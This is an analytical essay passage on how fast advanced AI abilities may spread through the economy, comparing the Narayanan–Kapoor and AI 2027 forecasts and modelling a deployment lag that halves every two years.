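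The risks in earlier sections depend partly on who has to wait. The limit on GPT-5.6 applied to OpenAI's customers but not to its own researchers. Controls on foreign nationals could in principle also restrict researchers, many of whom are foreign nationals, but the government would have to enforce them inside the company. A release rule can also concentrate power. The Center for American Progress gives the hypothetical example of a government that secretly lets one political party use a new model before an election and denies it to the other.

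### Where the two camps disagree

Much of the argument about barriers concerns AI that doesn't exist yet. In the joint statement, both teams expect that until strong AGI arrives, industries will hand over tasks gradually and people will switch to new tasks when AI takes over their old ones. Strong AGI would change this, because by definition it would learn the new tasks at least as well as people could.

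The two teams disagree about whether such an AI can arrive soon, without long feedback from the real world. Narayanan and Kapoor expect many jobs in which humans outperform the best AI for at least the next 50 years. They say their view would have failed or stopped being useful if companies developed and deployed strong AGI within a decade. The slow adoption of AI in today's hospitals can't settle the disagreement, because both teams predicted it.

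The statement's dates are already outdated. In November 2025, the median forecasts for strong AGI were 2030 for Daniel Kokotajlo, 2033 for Thomas Larsen and 2035 for Eli Lifland. Both teams thought strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029, and that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. The prediction about science has already proved wrong, at least in mathematics.

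The *AI 2027* team's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median forecast for an AI that could replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported only slightly shorter timelines.

Then METR published its estimate of how fast Anthropic's research was accelerating. On 10 November, Lifland and colleagues gave a 35 to 65% chance that an AI able to beat top experts at virtually all tasks and automate all white-collar work would exist before 2028. Such an AI is close to what the joint statement called strong AGI. Their methods gave dates from February 2027 to mid-2028 for an AI that could replace a company's human researchers.

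Such a large change in three months is a reason to take the danger seriously, but also to expect more surprises. In August, even the most aggressive model from Lifland and colleagues gave less than a 4% chance of the acceleration that METR's estimate implied for November. They could not establish why their model had been wrong.

The new forecast gives little information about how strong the barriers are. It assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI development by much, although the forecasters want companies and governments to do so. It also predicts when an AI will exist, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor's concession applies only if the AI is also deployed. If the forecast is right, though, the period in which both camps expect ordinary, gradual diffusion may be nearly over.

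### A 20-year lag that halves every two years

The size of the lag matters less if AI can shorten it. Suppose that with today's AI, a new ability would take 20 years to come into wide use, and that every two years of AI progress halves the time that such a change takes. Organisations that have already started also benefit from the better AI, so their pace of change doubles every two years. After T years they have made as much progress as they would have made at today's pace in:

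(2/ln 2) × (2^(T/2) − 1) years

They finish when this reaches 20, after about six years. In the sixth year alone they make as much progress as they would in nearly seven years at today's pace.

The table compares this with a lag fixed at 20 years. All the figures are years from now.

| Ability first exists | In wide use, fixed lag | In wide use, shrinking lag |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 6.0 |
| 2 | 22 | 6.3 |
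| 4 | 24 | 6.9 |
| 8 | 28 | 9.0 |

With a shrinking lag, abilities that appear eight years apart come into wide use only three years apart, rather than eight as they would with a fixed lag. Society would have to deal with all of them at nearly the same time, and the slow early years would make people overestimate how much time was left. After two years, for example, organisations would have done only about 14% of the work needed for the first ability, with four years to go.

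Steps that AI can't speed up set a minimum for the lag. Suppose that five of the 20 years are spent waiting for things like long medical studies, and that AI speeds up only the other 15. The whole process takes about ten years if the wait comes last, but about seven if it comes first, because organisations then do the rest of the work later, with much better AI. Modelers therefore need to know when the fixed steps occur as well as how long they take.

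Leicht's argument points the other way. If resistance halved the pace of change every two years, organisations would never make more than about three years' worth of progress at the initial pace, which is about a seventh of what wide use of the ability requires. A constant halving seems too strong an assumption in either direction, but the difference between reaching wide use in six years and never reaching it shows how much the outcome depends on the trend.

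### Observations that would support each view

The most useful evidence would come from comparing the deployment lags of similar abilities that appear at different times. Medical AI that matches doctors in research studies often needs another three to five years before wide deployment. Systems that reach that point two years from now should still need three to five years if the lag is fixed, but roughly half as long if it halves every two years.

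Comparing different kinds of work would be misleading, because programmers face fewer barriers than doctors or lawyers. The average lag could appear to grow as AI moves into fields with more barriers, even if the lag was shrinking in every field.

Records from regulators would help show why a lag had changed. If Utah approved later AI pilots faster because earlier ones had produced good evidence, or if hospitals used AI to redesign their own work in months, that would support the view that the lag is shrinking. A growing queue of proposals would favor Leicht's view, as would the government holding each new model longer than the last. If a lag shortened only after a country waived its rules, that would be evidence of competition between governments, and wouldn't show that AI could integrate itself.

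None of this would show how a strong AGI would spread. The clearest test will come if an AI can learn and do a whole office job for less than a person costs, in a field where no law requires a human. If most employers still haven't switched two years later, barriers are stronger than *AI 2027* assumes. If most switch within months, today's slow adoption will have been a poor guide to later adoption.
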